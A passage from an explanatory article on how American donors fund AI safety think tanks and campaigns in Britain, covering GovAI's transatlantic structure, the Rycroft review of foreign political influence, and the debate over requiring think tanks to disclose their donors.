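The limit matters less to GovAI because it is mainly a research institute. Its *Cookie Policy* identifies the American body as the parent and the British company limited by guarantee as the subsidiary. Most GovAI staff nevertheless work in Britain, according to *General Counsel*, a job advertisement for its first in-house lawyer. This structure lets American foundations give to an American charity, which can then pay for research in London.

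That convenience creates paperwork. The lawyer's duties included following lobbying rules in the United States, Britain and the EU, and tracking what the two bodies charge each other. The advertised salary was $150,000 to $210,000. A small campaign could not afford such a post and would have to buy advice by the hour or rely on volunteers.

### Do American donors shape European AI policy?

The charge that American donors influence British AI policy became prominent in 2023, when Politico reported links between a few wealthy American donors and people who advised the British government on AI. Critics argued that this money had drawn ministers' attention to the risk of human extinction and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination.

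The Rycroft review raised a broader version of the concern with the government in March 2026. Besides the threat from hostile states, it identified a potential new threat from foreign actors and private citizens, "including from allies like the United States", who interfere in other countries' politics for their own ends. It did not accuse any AI safety group of this. It accepted that political ideas have always crossed borders and that much foreign influence is legitimate if it is open.

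The strongest criticism of the donors is that there are so few of them. GovAI has stated that most of its funding to that point had come from Open Philanthropy. One foundation gave almost all of the donations the Future of Life Institute received in 2025, and the institute has helped to fund The Future Society. An official who hears the same advice from several groups may take it for a wide consensus without knowing that their money comes from a few connected sources.

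The groups defend themselves mainly by pointing to their independence. GovAI says in a statement that it refuses gifts that it thinks might compromise its independence or accuracy, and takes no money from for-profit organisations. Its staff must withdraw from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest. In the same statement, GovAI acknowledged that Allan Dafoe, its founder and the chair of its advisory board, also worked at Google DeepMind, so refusing corporate donations did not remove every tie to the industry.

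Such policies can stop a donor from dictating a report's conclusions, but they can't do much about the donor's choice of whom to fund. A foundation that thinks extinction is the most important risk can fund researchers who already agree, give them complete freedom, and still change which arguments reach ministers. Most philanthropy works this way, including the funding of research on discrimination by AI.

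The companies on the other side of many of these arguments are largely American too, and they meet British ministers far more often than ControlAI does. Donors may have helped put the risk of human extinction on the agenda, but Parliament has not passed the ban or the shutdown power that ControlAI wants. The published evidence supports the claim that American money pays for a large part of the AI safety side of the debate, but not the stronger claim that this money controls European policy.

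#### Who should check a think tank's funding

Many of the groups in this dispute are think tanks, and Britain has no special rules for them. Those that are charities follow charity law, and the rest follow the same election rules as other campaigners. Rycroft saw a real risk that foreign donors would use such organisations as channels for more partisan activity.

Rycroft's review placed the first responsibility on ministers and senior officials, who should satisfy themselves about a think tank's funding before agreeing to meet it. Members of the UK's legislatures should broadly do the same. The government should also monitor the sector, with the Charity Commission's help where appropriate, and be ready to act if this approach proved too weak. The review did not propose that think tanks name their donors.

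Rycroft explained the caution to MPs in June. The Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Rycroft's view that think tanks "add huge value to the policy process" and that Britain has too little good policy thinking, so any regulation would have to avoid limiting proper debate. Rycroft was much more concerned about campaigning, and called it "not acceptable" that foreign money can pay for non-party campaigns outside regulated periods.

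Ministers often have no way to check a group's funding. A minister's office could find out from GovAI's website who its main funders are, but not how much each one gives. If a think tank published nothing about its funding, the office would have to ask and take the answer on trust. A duty to publish large gifts would be more reliable and would treat all groups alike. It would also identify donors to unpopular causes, which is a serious problem for some human rights groups but a smaller one for a foundation that already lists its grants in a public tax return.

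In its July response to Rycroft, the government agreed that foreign money in think tanks and lobbying deserves careful consideration, and said it would look at opportunities for more work. It proposed no duty to disclose donors and gave no date. In its promised consultation on non-party campaigning, it wants to avoid unduly burdening groups engaged in legitimate advocacy. Until the law changes, an American foundation can keep funding AI policy research in London without the foundation or the recipient having to tell the British public.
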